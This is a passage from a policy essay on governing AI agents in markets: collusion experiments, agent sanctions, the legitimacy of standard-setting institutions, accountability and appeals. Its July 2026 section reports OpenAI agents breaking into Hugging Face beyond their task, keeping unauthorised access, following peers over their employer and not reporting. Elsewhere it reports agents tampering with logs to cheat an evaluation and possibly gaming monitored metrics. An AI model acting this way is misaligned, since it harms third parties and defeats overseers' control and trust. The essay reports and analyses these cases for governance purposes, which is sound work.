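The graph lowered the collusion tier by 1.28 standard deviations, concentration by 1.05 and specialisation by 1.51 compared with no governance. Compared with the written prohibition, it lowered them by 1.21, 0.92 and 1.50. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect. The average tier fell in all six pairings. The prohibition lowered the average tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

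In Hadfield and Weingast's boycott model, a system that works well involves little punishment because sellers anticipate it. Here the institution acted in 81 of 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so the threat of punishment alone often wasn't enough.

### From market shares to contested norms

The experiment is good evidence that enforcement can reduce market division between two AI firms. It is weaker evidence that enforcement works where written rules fail, because the regimes differed in more than their penalties. Under the governance graph, firms got a notice every round with their current status and advice to diversify across products, while firms under the written prohibition saw the same text every time. The researchers also tuned the fines in pilot runs but used a single fixed prohibition. A fourth regime, with the notices but no fines, would show how much the penalties contributed.

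The Oracle also looked for concentration and specialisation, the same two things the researchers used to measure success, so firms could have learned to keep those figures low without competing harder. The lower profits suggest they did compete more, but the fines could also explain some of the drop.

Other research suggests that written prohibitions can sometimes help. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that telling agents not to collude had some effect in a pricing game, but notes that firms may have no incentive to do this and regulators may be unable to verify it. A simpler remedy may be to require only the few largest firms to play their best response to the market, which reduced collusion in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026). *Sticky Collusion* (2026) adds that interventions like the governance graph act on collusion as it forms, so collusion might be harder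 to break up if the institution is introduced late.

A governance graph would be much harder to apply to political pressure than to collusion. The Oracle can look for collusion without establishing why a firm specialises or finding messages between firms. This helps because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, collusion may leave no detectable communication. But suppose a retailer drops a supplier the day after the official's message, and the supplier has also delivered late twice. The decision is wrongful only if the message caused it, and market data can't show that. Data from many retailers might show that they drop suppliers criticised by officials three times as often as similar suppliers, but not which decisions were wrongful. If the complaint is about workers' treatment, people may also disagree about whether dropping the supplier was wrong at all.

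A program can check whether the agent sent a query after the official's message, waited for the ruling, followed it and kept a record. A governance graph could enforce those steps, perhaps with a warning for the first missed query and a requirement for human approval after the third. Juries would still decide the content of the rulings. These checks wouldn't catch an agent that wrote misleading queries, so someone would also have to compare a sample of queries with the original messages.

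### Should AI agents punish others?

Hadfield and her collaborators want agents to impose sanctions as well as obey rulings, and the boycott model helps explain why. In the earlier illustration, the seller gained 3 by cheating and lost 2 for each buyer who left, so only a boycott by both buyers deterred it. If one buyer is replaced by an AI agent that never boycotts, the seller still gains 1 by cheating, so it will cheat. The remaining human buyer also has no reason to start a boycott that nobody will join. A few indifferent agents could therefore undermine sanctions that people would otherwise impose.

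Ng and Shen's simulated market offers some evidence about which sanctions work. Eighteen self-interested agents, running on DeepSeek-V3, each made one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. The researchers gradually added up to 16 agents that always cheated. When agents could cut ties with cheats and find new partners, with the help of reputation scores, honest agents gained 12% more than in a market where they could only talk. When agents could pay to punish others, honest agents gained 43% less, and the researchers say this was because agents left the punishing to someone else. Refusing to trade may therefore be more practical than costlier punishments. But the best result, 29% above the talk-only market, came from a neutral mediator that carried out trades so that neither side could cheat. (Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the smaller differences could be due to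 chance.)

A mediator could also reduce the need for sanctions in the dispute over the unpaid small-claims judgment. An escrow service could hold the money and release it when the supplier delivers the next order, so neither side would have to boycott the other.

Errors are a bigger problem when agents do the punishing. Suppose 50 retailers buy from 10,000 suppliers, and each retailer wrongly refuses 1% of them. If the retailers make their mistakes independently, the average supplier loses half a customer, and hardly any lose more than three. If they all rely on the same faulty ruling, the total is still 5,000 wrongful refusals, but 100 suppliers lose all 50 customers and are ruined. Using different models might not prevent this, since *Generative Gap Filling* found that models from different families tend to reach similar results.

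Agents could also create private blacklists by sharing warnings that suppliers never see. A competitor could add a false complaint, or a retailer could cite an old accusation as an excuse not to pay a bill. In the most damaging attack on Ng and Shen's mediated market, hostile agents attached unverifiable insinuations to real trades and made bait offers. Over one 50-round stretch, trade between honest agents was 28.5% lower than when the hostile agents simply cheated.

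A sensible starting point would be refusals that don't require an agent to judge someone's whole record. An agent can turn down a supplier's bribe or its request to lie to a regulator without deciding whether anyone else should deal with that supplier. Boycotting a supplier for what it did to others should require a published ruling that names the supplier, gives reasons and has an expiry date. If the supplier is small and depends on a few large customers, a person should also confirm the boycott before any agent acts on it.

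## What would make such an institution legitimate

A supplier could lose most of its customers because of an MSI's ruling, so it may reasonably ask what gives the MSI the right to issue one. A sensible ruling doesn't establish that right, because many sensible people have no right to decide who gets a contract. The trust of most suppliers doesn't establish it either, because they could be mistaken.

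### Good behaviour, trust and the right to decide

Suppose a software developer trains purchasing agents never to drop a supplier at an official's request. The agents follow the rule, and suppliers can back any candidate without losing business. But the developer consulted nobody, gave no reasons and can change the rule at any time. When suppliers find out, many object that a foreign company is deciding how politics and business should mix in their town. Although the agents behave well, the people affected don't accept the developer's authority, and they have a fair argument that they shouldn't have to.

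Now suppose the retailers' association adopts the same rule, publishes its rulings and wins the trust of nine in ten suppliers. The suppliers don't know that the three largest retailers choose which complaints reach a jury and never let through complaints about themselves. The association has legitimacy in the sociological sense because people believe its power is rightful, but it lacks legitimacy in the normative sense because that belief is mistaken.

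Christoph Engel (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that people may have a duty to obey rightful power even when they dislike a decision. They may have no such duty if the power isn't rightful, and Germany's constitution even grants a right to resist illegitimate government. A survey can measure how many people think they ought to obey, but it can't establish whether they are right.

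People can easily see an institution as legitimate when its authority isn't justified. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) cites a study in China which found that legal form alone, without guarantees of rights or independent courts, made policies seem more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. In the boycott model, legal attributes such as clarity and stability help people coordinate, but the Chinese result suggests that similar features can also make an unjust rule seem legitimate.

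### Consent, fair procedure and good results

Many philosophers hold that power is rightful when the people subject to it have authorised it. The argument for this view is strongest where informed and decent people still disagree. Retailers, suppliers and customers, for example, could think carefully about the unproven allegation against a supplier and reach different answers. No expert can show that one group's answer should bind the others. If everyone affected has an equal say in choosing the answer, or in choosing who decides, nobody has to submit to somebody else's opinion merely because that person owns the software.

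Consent is a difficult basis for legitimacy because hardly anyone has actually consented to the authorities they live under. Engel notes that some philosophers, such as John Locke, appealed to actual consent, and others, such as John Rawls, to hypothetical consent. Hypothetical consent is easier to claim and so easier to abuse, because an association could always say that its suppliers would have agreed.

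A fair and public procedure gives people who lose grounds to accept the outcome. A supplier whose complaint fails must still live with the ruling, but it has reason to accept it if it got a hearing, knows why it lost and can see the same rule applied to its rivals. But a fair procedure doesn't by itself give an institution the right to decide. If a man's neighbours held impeccable hearings on whether he should keep his shop, he would still be entitled to ignore their decision.

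Good results can also support authority. The philosopher Joseph Raz based authority on the service it provides to the people it governs. Suppose a state MSI tells agents within seconds whether a court order is genuine. Agents that use the service will respect court orders more reliably than agents that guess, and nobody needs to vote on each answer. When critics complained that voters had little control over the European Union, political scientists defended it in a similar way, by pointing to achievements such as the common market.

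Justifying an institution by its results is harder when people disagree about which results are good. An MSI can't justify its rule on unproven allegations this way until somebody has decided how to weigh a wrongly ruined supplier against workers whose abuse continues. The legitimacy of a service that checks court orders could therefore rest mainly on its accuracy, while a standard on disputed allegations also needs authorisation. Political scientists call legitimacy from authorisation "input legitimacy", from procedure "throughput legitimacy" and from results "output legitimacy". These sources can reinforce one another. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) points out that sharing power among many people may produce better decisions than leaving it to a few.

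### What people accept in experiments

Engel and his colleagues tested how much people value having a say. Participants earned money through a tedious task and paid a 30% tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default, a random draw picked the recipient, but participants could pay for a system that gave them some influence. They paid more for systems that gave them more influence, and evaded less tax under those systems. Most participants also expected others to vote for recipients they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to get the result they preferred, so the findings support authorisation less than they seem to.

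Results also seemed to matter most in a German experiment on wind turbines. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports how 1,205 people responded after reading about one of two ways to choose sites. Either a citizens' council shortlisted the sites, or an AI system did, using data that included how well local people accepted wind power. Officials had the final say in both cases. Participants thought that citizens had more influence with the council, but the difference was only 0.23 points on a five-point scale, and even the council scored only about 3. There was no significant difference in how fair people thought the process was or how far they accepted the decision. People's attitudes to wind power predicted their acceptance much better than who had drawn up the shortlist.

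That survey took place in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that people have since become less accepting of AI decisions. People also seem to care whether AI assists officials or replaces them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an earlier German experiment in which participants consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate.

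Even AI that works well can make people feel less in control. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), 1,198 people in the UK read about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. Compared with descriptions of human officials, descriptions of beneficial AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but also raised people's sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5. Some descriptions added that the government would come to depend on the AI, that its reasoning was opaque, or that people couldn't fully challenge its decisions. Any one of these warnings raised the sense of lost control to about 5.4 and lowered trust below the level for human officials.

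Wuttke and colleagues worry about "failure by success", in which early gains encourage governments to rely on AI until people notice what they have given up. But no version of the text in their experiment described AI decisions that people could easily challenge, so the experiment can't show whether a good appeals process would have helped.

People's attitudes to AI also affect whether they will join a deliberation it facilitates. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks such as summarising, fact-checking and translating, and varied at random whether a human or an AI did each one. People were less willing to take part and expected lower quality when the descriptions said an AI did the tasks, especially if they saw AI as risky. An MSI that used AI facilitators could therefore end up with an assembly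 of AI enthusiasts, and balancing the members by age and education wouldn't correct this.

Most participants in these experiments were reacting to a description of a system they had not used. Their lack of direct experience may matter less than one would expect. *King's College London's Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports on more than 1,500 workers who took tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss". The experience had little effect on their views about AI in government, but factual information about the technology changed those views significantly.

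*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether people on the losing side will accept a decision. In the study, 181 US crowdworkers voted on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage. About half had first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a chart of where other participants stood and could listen to clips from their interviews. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

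Among people who hadn't given an interview, the chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77. It had no clear effect on which policies they supported, so they seem to have trusted a decision they still disagreed with. Interviewees felt more heard, but the chart raised their trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees had invested more and so took losing harder. An MSI that collects suppliers' stories should expect those suppliers to react the same way when it rules against them.

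The decisions were simulated. To make everyone lose, the researchers chose which profiles each person saw so that average support matched the result. One participant suspected that the percentages were fake, then heard their own recording and concluded, correctly, that the profiles were genuine, even though the result was not. The researchers needed this set-up to study how people react to losing, but an institution could use the same kind of display to win trust for a decision it had fixed in advance.

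### Abiri's three principles

Abiri argues that making AI systems behave well doesn't settle by what right anyone sets their objectives. Social media let far more people publish, but the public still questioned why a handful of firms should make the rules. The law can't manufacture trust, in his view, but it can create conditions in which people are likely to recognise power as rightful. Clear and stable rules help with this. In a democracy, people also need to see the rules as their own, made by institutions that speak for them. He proposes three principles, which would ask the following of an MSI:

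- **Integration:** bodies that people already accept as rule-makers should make the rules. A state MSI could get its standards adopted by statute or through an agency's normal rule-making. The retailers' association could write a code under a regulator's supervision, with published reasons, scheduled reviews and a duty to answer petitions for change.
- **Familiarity:** ordinary people should be able to find the rules, understand what the AI is doing and predict outcomes well enough to act. A small supplier should be able to work out, before speaking at a rally, whether it is risking a contract. It would need a plain-language rulebook in one permanent place and notice of important changes. A published reward model wouldn't be enough, even if agents could use it easily.
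- **Contestation:** someone who loses should get a prompt and impartial second look, an explanation and, where the first ruling was wrong, a remedy.

These principles concern sociological legitimacy, so they describe what tends to earn recognition. They can give the wrong answer where people recognise a bad authority. If the official who wants the supplier dropped also controls the town council, integration would give her control of the MSI. People would know who had made the rule, and the supplier would still lose its contract for opposing her. Contestation would help only if a body outside her control reviewed the decision.

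Issuing verdicts quickly may also make it harder for suppliers to stay familiar with them, since few will read a new set every week. An MSI could therefore use its weekly verdicts only to apply existing rules.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board as a court-like body to review its decisions about what people may post. The Board has a charter, publishes reasoned opinions and tries to build precedent. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company.

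Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary and push a company to reason more carefully. Oversight bodies like this one have also improved transparency, and a user whose post has been removed benefits from getting a reasoned answer from outside the company.

Abiri, however, criticizes the Board as "legal mimicry", which may justify how Meta moderates posts but not giving Meta, or a board it created, so much power over public debate. He draws on the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who argues that the Board relies on Meta, which limits its independence, its access to data and the effect of its rulings. The legal scholar Rory Van Loo argues more generally that a company can adopt fair procedures without getting its authority from the people it governs. *Knight Institute's The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* expresses a related fear that private bodies such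 as Facebook's "Supreme Court" will replace regulation by elected governments.

The Board's defenders can argue that officials have an interest in silencing their critics, so many people would rather have a private board than a minister decide which posts stay up. This is a good reason to prefer the Board to unreviewed decisions by Meta or by a minister, but it relies on procedure and results and doesn't give the Board authorisation. A legislature could provide that authorisation without letting ministers decide cases, much as it sets up independent courts.

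A developer would repeat Meta's problem if it founded an MSI, paid for it, chose the first members and decided which questions they could hear. In their Knight Institute essay, Hadfield and her collaborators propose that developers not choose the members, which would avoid part of the problem. The MSI could still be dependent on the developer if the developer funded it and controlled its agenda.

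### How much power has moved

Ovadya and colleagues offer a way to check whether a company has really given up power. Their Democracy Levels, partly inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars, show how much control over a given kind of decision an organisation has transferred to a democratic process. Each level keeps the powers of the one before:

| Level | What the developer hands over | A rule on political pressure |
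|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The developer writes the rule. |
| 1 | Giving advice | An assembly makes suggestions, and the developer uses the ones it likes. |
| 2 | Writing the decision | The assembly writes a finished rule, which applies unless the developer vetoes or amends it on grounds or by a process set in advance. |
| 3 | The final say | The developer can't veto the rule, unless an agreed process finds it infeasible. |
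| 4 | Starting the process | A binding assembly meets automatically, for example before every major release. |
| 5 | Designing the process | Democratic bodies also decide when assemblies meet and how they work, and check one another. |

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI reached Level 1 because the company decided when to ask the public and what to do with the answers. Anthropic later used one clause from the exercise to train a released model. If the company had fixed in advance its criteria for editing and rejecting principles, the exercise could have reached Level 2. A binding promise to adopt the results would have made it Level 3.

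The citizens' council in the German wind experiment is a public process with a similar limit. It produces a list of sites, but nothing happens until officials approve them, so it belongs at Level 1. It would reach Level 2 if the sites went ahead by default and officials could reject them only on grounds set beforehand.

The Oversight Board is at Level 4 for individual posts and Level 1 for Meta's general policies, on which it can only advise. But Meta didn't design it to represent the public, so a high level doesn't make a body democratic. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately, asking for example whether the members are representative and well informed and whether the process can withstand manipulation. They warn that giving more power to a poor process could bind everyone to a bad decision. An MSI is more likely to have a good process with too little power. Even if it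 chose and briefed its members well, it would be at Level 1 if developers could ignore its standard.

### Which public decides for a global model?

Suppose a developer asks users in three countries whether purchasing agents should refuse to buy from farms where 14-year-olds work after school. Country A has 100 million users, and 40% of them say yes. Countries B and C have 10 million users each, and 80% say yes. The proposal fails with about 47% support if every user counts equally, but passes with about 67% if every country does. The farming families may have no vote at all, because they may live in a fourth country where nobody uses the agents.

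Abiri doubts that any single global settlement would be recognized everywhere. He suggests that national or local forums write a base set of rules for global models, to which communities add local "overlays". The base rules might forbid dangerous work by children, for example, while each country decides about after-school jobs. This works for decisions that stay within one country, but when an agent in one country buys from a farm in another, somebody still has to decide whose overlay applies.

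We can narrow the problem by asking which decisions need public involvement. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing a decision is stronger when it affects outsiders, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. By this test, each user can choose how chatty their own agent is. But the rule about farms could destroy the income of families who never chose to deal with an AI agent, so those families have a stronger claim to a say in it than most users do.

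No formula gives the right number of seats for those families. An MSI could publish its results under several reasonable weightings, by user, by country and by how much people stand to lose. Which public decides matters little if the results agree, but if they differ, as in the example, the MSI should be slow to impose one worldwide rule.

### Protecting minorities from the standard

Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, imagines a town that votes on whether to allow a mosque. Four in five residents think Islam is a false religion that sends people to hell, so the mosque probably won't get built. Masley values deliberation about specific government decisions but doesn't want it to extend this far into everyday life. A democratic standard for AI agents could affect much of everyday life. If a majority told purchasing agents to avoid suppliers whose values offend the community,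 a Muslim baker could lose every large customer in the same week.

Better representation is only a partial remedy. If a minority makes up 4% of the population, a random panel of 30 will include none of its members about 29% of the time. A reserved seat would guarantee the group a voice, but the other 29 members could still outvote it. An MSI could instead require support from every major opinion group, as Anthropic tried to do with its consensus score. But this gives each group something close to a veto, including a group that wants to keep the baker out of business.

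The more reliable protection is to bar the MSI from deciding some questions. Abiri proposes that a public constitution for AI specify "exclusion zones", and Hadfield and her collaborators accept that a community may decide to leave some choices to individuals. A state MSI could take its limits from the country's bill of rights, and courts could enforce them. A private association would have to write limits into its charter and accept an outside judge.

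The agents would need limits on their obedience too. In the Knight Institute essay, Hadfield and her collaborators describe ordinary people's refusal to obey unlawful decrees as an important defence of democracy. Their example is a government that tells private employers to fire its critics. If agents that carried out every ruling replaced these people, this defence would be lost. An agent should therefore pause and alert a person when a ruling appears to exceed the MSI's powers, but it should have no discretion beyond that.

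### Consulting people after the decision

Suppose the retailers sign a five-year contract for agents that drop a supplier as soon as anyone makes an allegation, and then hold an assembly on "responsible purchasing". If nothing the assembly decides can change the contract, the assembly can't authorise it, however well it deliberates. It can still do useful work, such as finding mistakes or deciding how agents should treat suppliers in cases the contract doesn't cover. The retailers could honestly claim the assembly's authority only for that work.

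Abiri gives three conditions for public authorship to be more than ceremonial. Participants must credibly represent the public, the materials and proceedings must be open to review, and the institution must either adopt the results or justify departing from them. The retailers could meet all three and still leave the assembly nothing to decide, so they should also publish, before its first meeting, what it can still change and what would happen if it said no. Asking participants afterwards whether they trusted the process wouldn't reveal this problem, since Fulay and colleagues raised trust in results they had chosen themselves.

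A later vote with the power to cancel the agents could authorise them from then on, though it wouldn't excuse the earlier decision. Even that vote would be less independent than it looked because, as the Knight Institute essay on regulation argues, AI systems can shape the preferences that democracies are supposed to act on. After five years, residents might think it normal for a supplier to be dropped after one complaint. Cancelling also has to remain practical. If the retailers have dismissed the staff who used to choose suppliers, nobody will be left to do the buying once the agents are switched off.

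## Who answers for decisions, and how they are challenged

A supplier that loses a contract because of a mistaken ruling needs to be able to complain to a person or body that is obliged to act on the complaint. Accountability has five parts: who answers, to whom, for what, on what evidence and with what consequence. An arrangement can have four of them and still fail. For example, an association might publish every ruling and admit every mistake, but if nobody can make it pay compensation or change a rule, the supplier has no remedy beyond the admission.

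### One wrong ruling and four parties

Suppose the local official tells the retailer that labour inspectors have visited the supplier's factory. This is true, but the visit was routine, and the inspectors said in a public report that they found nothing wrong. A purchasing manager forwards the message to the agent with the note "sort this out today". The agent queries the retailers' MSI. The MSI's predictive model treats the visit as proof of abuse and outputs a ruling that the agent must drop the supplier. The agent cancels the contract, and the supplier loses $40,000 in profit.

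Everyone involved has an excuse. The retailer followed a ruling, the MSI relied on the query, the developer trained the model to respect the MSI, and the manager never mentioned cancelling anything. It helps to ask each party only about what it controlled:

| Who answers | For what | To whom | On what evidence | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MSI** | The ruling and its model's error rate | An appeal body outside the association | The query, the ruling and past audits | Withdraws the ruling, fixes the model, shares the cost |
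| **Developer** | An agent that didn't look up a public report | The retailer, or a regulator with power over it | Test results and the agent's transcript | Fixes the agent, shares the cost |
| **Retailer** | Letting an agent cancel contracts without approval | The supplier | The agent's permissions and log | Restores the contract or pays compensation |
| **Manager** | A hasty, vague instruction | Her employer | Her note | A warning, or dismissal if she knew the truth |

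(The official should answer too, to voters and perhaps to a court, if she sent the message to punish an opponent.)

An investigator can separate some of these causes by running the case many times, since language models don't always give the same answer. Suppose the MSI's model rules against the supplier in 90 of 100 runs of the original query, but in only 5 of 100 when the inspection report is attached. The missing report then made most of the difference, and the investigator still has to find out whose job it was to fetch it. If the figure had stayed near 90 with the report attached, the fault would lie mainly in the MSI's model.

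The supplier shouldn't have to wait for this investigation. Say the investigator eventually puts half the blame on the MSI, 30% on the retailer and 20% on the developer. If the supplier had to pursue each of them, it would bring three claims, for $20,000, $12,000 and $8,000, and legal costs could easily use up the smaller ones. If the retailer had to pay the full $40,000 and then recover $28,000 from the other two, it would do that work instead, and it has the logs and the lawyers. Courts in many countries use a similar rule when several parties cause one loss.

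Retailers would object that they have little reason to follow an MSI's rulings if doing so doesn't protect them. As a compromise, a retailer that sent an accurate query and followed the ruling could owe compensation but no penalty. The supplier's right to compensation might also have to come from the association's charter, because the law often leaves retailers free to drop a supplier. The charter would then need to let suppliers enforce that right even though they aren't members.

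### Logs and reasons

The investigator can rerun the case only if somebody kept the original message, the query, the ruling and a record of each action the agent took. She also needs the versions of the standard, the MSI's model and the agent that were in use that day, and the old models must stay available as long as anyone can appeal.

Someone other than the retailer should hold a copy of the log, partly because agents may try to change it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that during the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to cheat an evaluation.

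A log is also useless if the retailer deletes it after 30 days and the supplier doesn't learn why it lost the contract until day 45. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after the July incident, directing it to keep everything related to the intrusion. A small supplier's letter wouldn't carry that much weight, but the association's charter could require all parties to preserve their records once a complaint arrives.

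The reasons for a ruling are harder to get right, and Abiri distinguishes two obstacles. Some models are too complex for anyone to follow how they reached a result, and some companies keep their models' workings secret to protect their business. Language models add a third obstacle because they can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with what determined the ruling. Rerunning the case is a partial check. If the stated reason is the factory visit, removing the visit from the query should usually change the result.

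A letter that reads "After considering all relevant factors, we have decided not to continue" gives the supplier nothing to dispute. A useful letter would identify the message the MSI relied on, the rule it applied and the evidence that would have changed the decision. The supplier could then reply the same day with the inspection report.

When nobody can explain individual decisions, Abiri would accept substitutes, including stable public principles about what a system will and won't do, short letters in plain language when the consequences are serious, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. The public principles would help least here, because the MSI could promise on its website never to punish suppliers on unproven allegations while its model still did so.

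### Notice, appeal and correction

A supplier may not realise there was a ruling to appeal against, since a contract that quietly lapses looks like ordinary business. The MSI's software should therefore notify a named firm whenever a ruling goes against it. If the matter can wait, the notice should go out before the agent acts, because it has little practical use once the retailer has signed with a competitor.

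The appeal then has to be decided in a different way from the first decision. In the earlier example, an MSI issued 10,000 predicted rulings a month and got about 660 wrong. If everyone harmed by those errors appealed to the same model with the same information, nearly all 660 would stand. A reviewer who was just as accurate as the model, but made unrelated mistakes, would leave only about 44 standing (6.6% of 660). That reviewer would also overturn some correct rulings, so close cases might need a larger panel.

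A human reviewer isn't necessarily independent. Someone with three minutes per case and the model's answer on the screen will tend to agree with it. Törnberg, writing about AI agents that review scientific papers, suggests recording each assessment before reviewers see one another's, which would also suit an appeal panel. The MSI can also check whether its appeals work. If random audits find errors in 6.6% of rulings, 500 appeals should produce at least 33 reversals, and probably many more, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. If the appeal body reversed none of them, the MSI would need to investigate it.

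Speed matters as much as independence in an appeal, because a bakery that loses its Christmas order in November gains little from winning in February. For perishable or seasonal goods, the appeal body could order the retailer to keep buying until it decides, although the retailer would bear the cost if the allegation proved true.

Abiri wants remedies to correct both the outcome and the rule. If the MSI restores this supplier's contract without fixing its own model, the next factory visit will produce the same mistake. If it fixes only the model, the supplier that exposed the problem gets nothing. An MSI could also avoid embarrassment by paying complainants quietly, one at a time, without ever admitting that the rule was wrong.

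When the MSI corrects a rule, it should also find the affected suppliers that never complained. Suppose its model made the same error about 40 factories and three of them appealed. The MSI could find the other 37 if it had kept its rulings in a searchable form and linked each one to the later rulings that relied on it. Törnberg proposes a similar record for science, which would link a correction to all later work that depends on the contested finding.

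### What administrative law already requires

Public bodies already have many of these duties. Administrative law, which governs how agencies use their powers, generally requires them to stay within their authority, give reasons, let the public take part in making rules and accept review by courts. Abiri draws on the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who catalogue how automation can undermine these duties. An agency may cut off somebody's benefits on opaque grounds, fail to explain what its system produced, or record too little about a decision for a court to review it. It may also change its policy by updating a model, without inviting the public comment that the change would otherwise require.

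A state MSI could easily make policy unintentionally through model updates. Retraining its predictive model on new verdicts might change how agents treat hundreds of suppliers, even if nobody has amended the written standard. The MSI could guard against this by running each new version on a fixed set of old cases and publishing every result that changed.

Abiri cites a 2024 White House memorandum that required US federal agencies to provide notice, human consideration and remedies when AI affected people's rights. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, which still calls for human oversight and a way to appeal when agencies use AI for "high-impact" purposes. Such memoranda apply to federal agencies, not private associations, and a later administration can withdraw them.

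The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also covers companies. Since 2018 it has restricted decisions that significantly affect a person and that a machine makes alone. Where it allows them under a contract or by consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an MSI's predicted ruling might count as the decision, even though the retailer's agent was the one that cancelled the contract. (The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions but keeps the right to contest significant ones.)

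Data protection law protects human beings but not companies, which leaves a gap for some suppliers. A baker who trades under her own name could use it, but she couldn't use it on behalf of her limited company. The company would depend on contract law and whatever rights the association chose to give it.

### Copied, replaced and wrong together

These arrangements assume that whoever made a decision will still exist in recognisable form when someone asks about it. But an operator can run a thousand copies of a purchasing agent, delete the one that made the mistake and change the underlying model overnight, so suspending "the agent" might punish nobody. Agents can also make the same error, as in the earlier example of 50 retailers that relied on one faulty ruling.

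This is why Törnberg holds operators responsible. He would keep records of what each agent did and which model it ran, so that operators remain accountable for an agent's actions after replacing it. An agent may still have some authority, such as judging other agents' work, but only under explicit rules and while its record justifies it. It must record its decisions and reasons, and those affected can appeal to someone independent.

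MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI research agents that Törnberg designed and runs, puts some of this into practice. It holds lasting operators accountable, keeps its rules in a versioned document that agents can read, and records decisions in a public log. Törnberg offers it as an illustration, so it isn't yet evidence that the principles work. He also warns that judging reviewers by their performance may reward conformity, that promoting the successful ones may concentrate power, and that an appeal body may share the biases of the people it reviews.

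The scheme is also weak for purchasing when an operator is a shell company with no assets, because such an operator can disappear almost as easily as an agent. The association could require each operator to post a bond or carry insurance, although this would be a heavier burden for small retailers.

The scheme also doesn't deal fully with shared errors. If 50 retailers wrongly refuse the same supplier, each operator has caused a fiftieth of the damage and may have acted reasonably on the information it had. None could see that the supplier was about to lose everything. The MSI could have seen it, because all 50 agents sent it queries, and perhaps the developer could have too. Both should therefore have their own duty to monitor total refusals, and to stop and check when refusals of one firm suddenly multiply.

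### What happened in July 2026

Törnberg's principle was easy to apply to the July 2026 incident because OpenAI had both built and deployed the agents, but the incident is harder to assess as a case about norms. The agents that broke into Hugging Face often recognised that hacking real companies was not part of their assignment, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). One noted that this was outside the intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Another refrained from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks" but kept using its unauthorised access.

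The agents sometimes asked one another on their message board what was allowed, so the board was starting to act as a classification institution, though nobody outside the group had given it any authority. This is not enough to call the result a normative social order, which would also require the agents to have punished those who broke their conventions.

This complicates the hope that agents will behave well if they learn to read norms. These agents had some idea of their employer's norms but gave more weight to what their peers were doing. Agents would have to give an MSI more weight than their peers, and they would also have to report to it. Only a handful of these agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. A dedicated reporting channel might have helped, or the agents might have ignored it too.

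OpenAI also failed to warn Hugging Face about the break-in. KQED reports that Hugging Face discovered and stopped it without OpenAI's help, and that OpenAI connected it to its own agents only days later. An operator can't warn the people its agents have harmed if it doesn't know what its agents are doing.

Outsiders then had to establish what had happened. Two staff members of the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact their full report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in it that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. This arrangement was better than an internal review, but the company still controlled the investigators' access.

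METR has since described what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. An auditor of the retailers' MSI would need much the same, plus the right to choose which rulings to examine. The audit would reassure suppliers without protecting them if the MSI picked the sample, paid the auditor and approved the report.

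Most of the pressure on OpenAI to answer for the incident has come from governments. Besides the 15 states' letter, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena in August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The suit concerns what OpenAI did or failed to do, so a court can hear it without deciding whether an AI agent can be guilty of anything.

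### Can an AI system be a minister?

In September 2025 Albania's government appointed Diella, a virtual assistant on its online services portal, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the appointment as a way to remove corruption from public procurement. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) notes that the new minister had no body, signature or passport.

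Diella still had the title in November 2026. JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports that "the virtual minister" used a video message on 17 November to introduce a new model of centralised procurement. But its everyday work seems much closer to an assistant's. Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi* describes it helping people find services on the portal and fill in forms.

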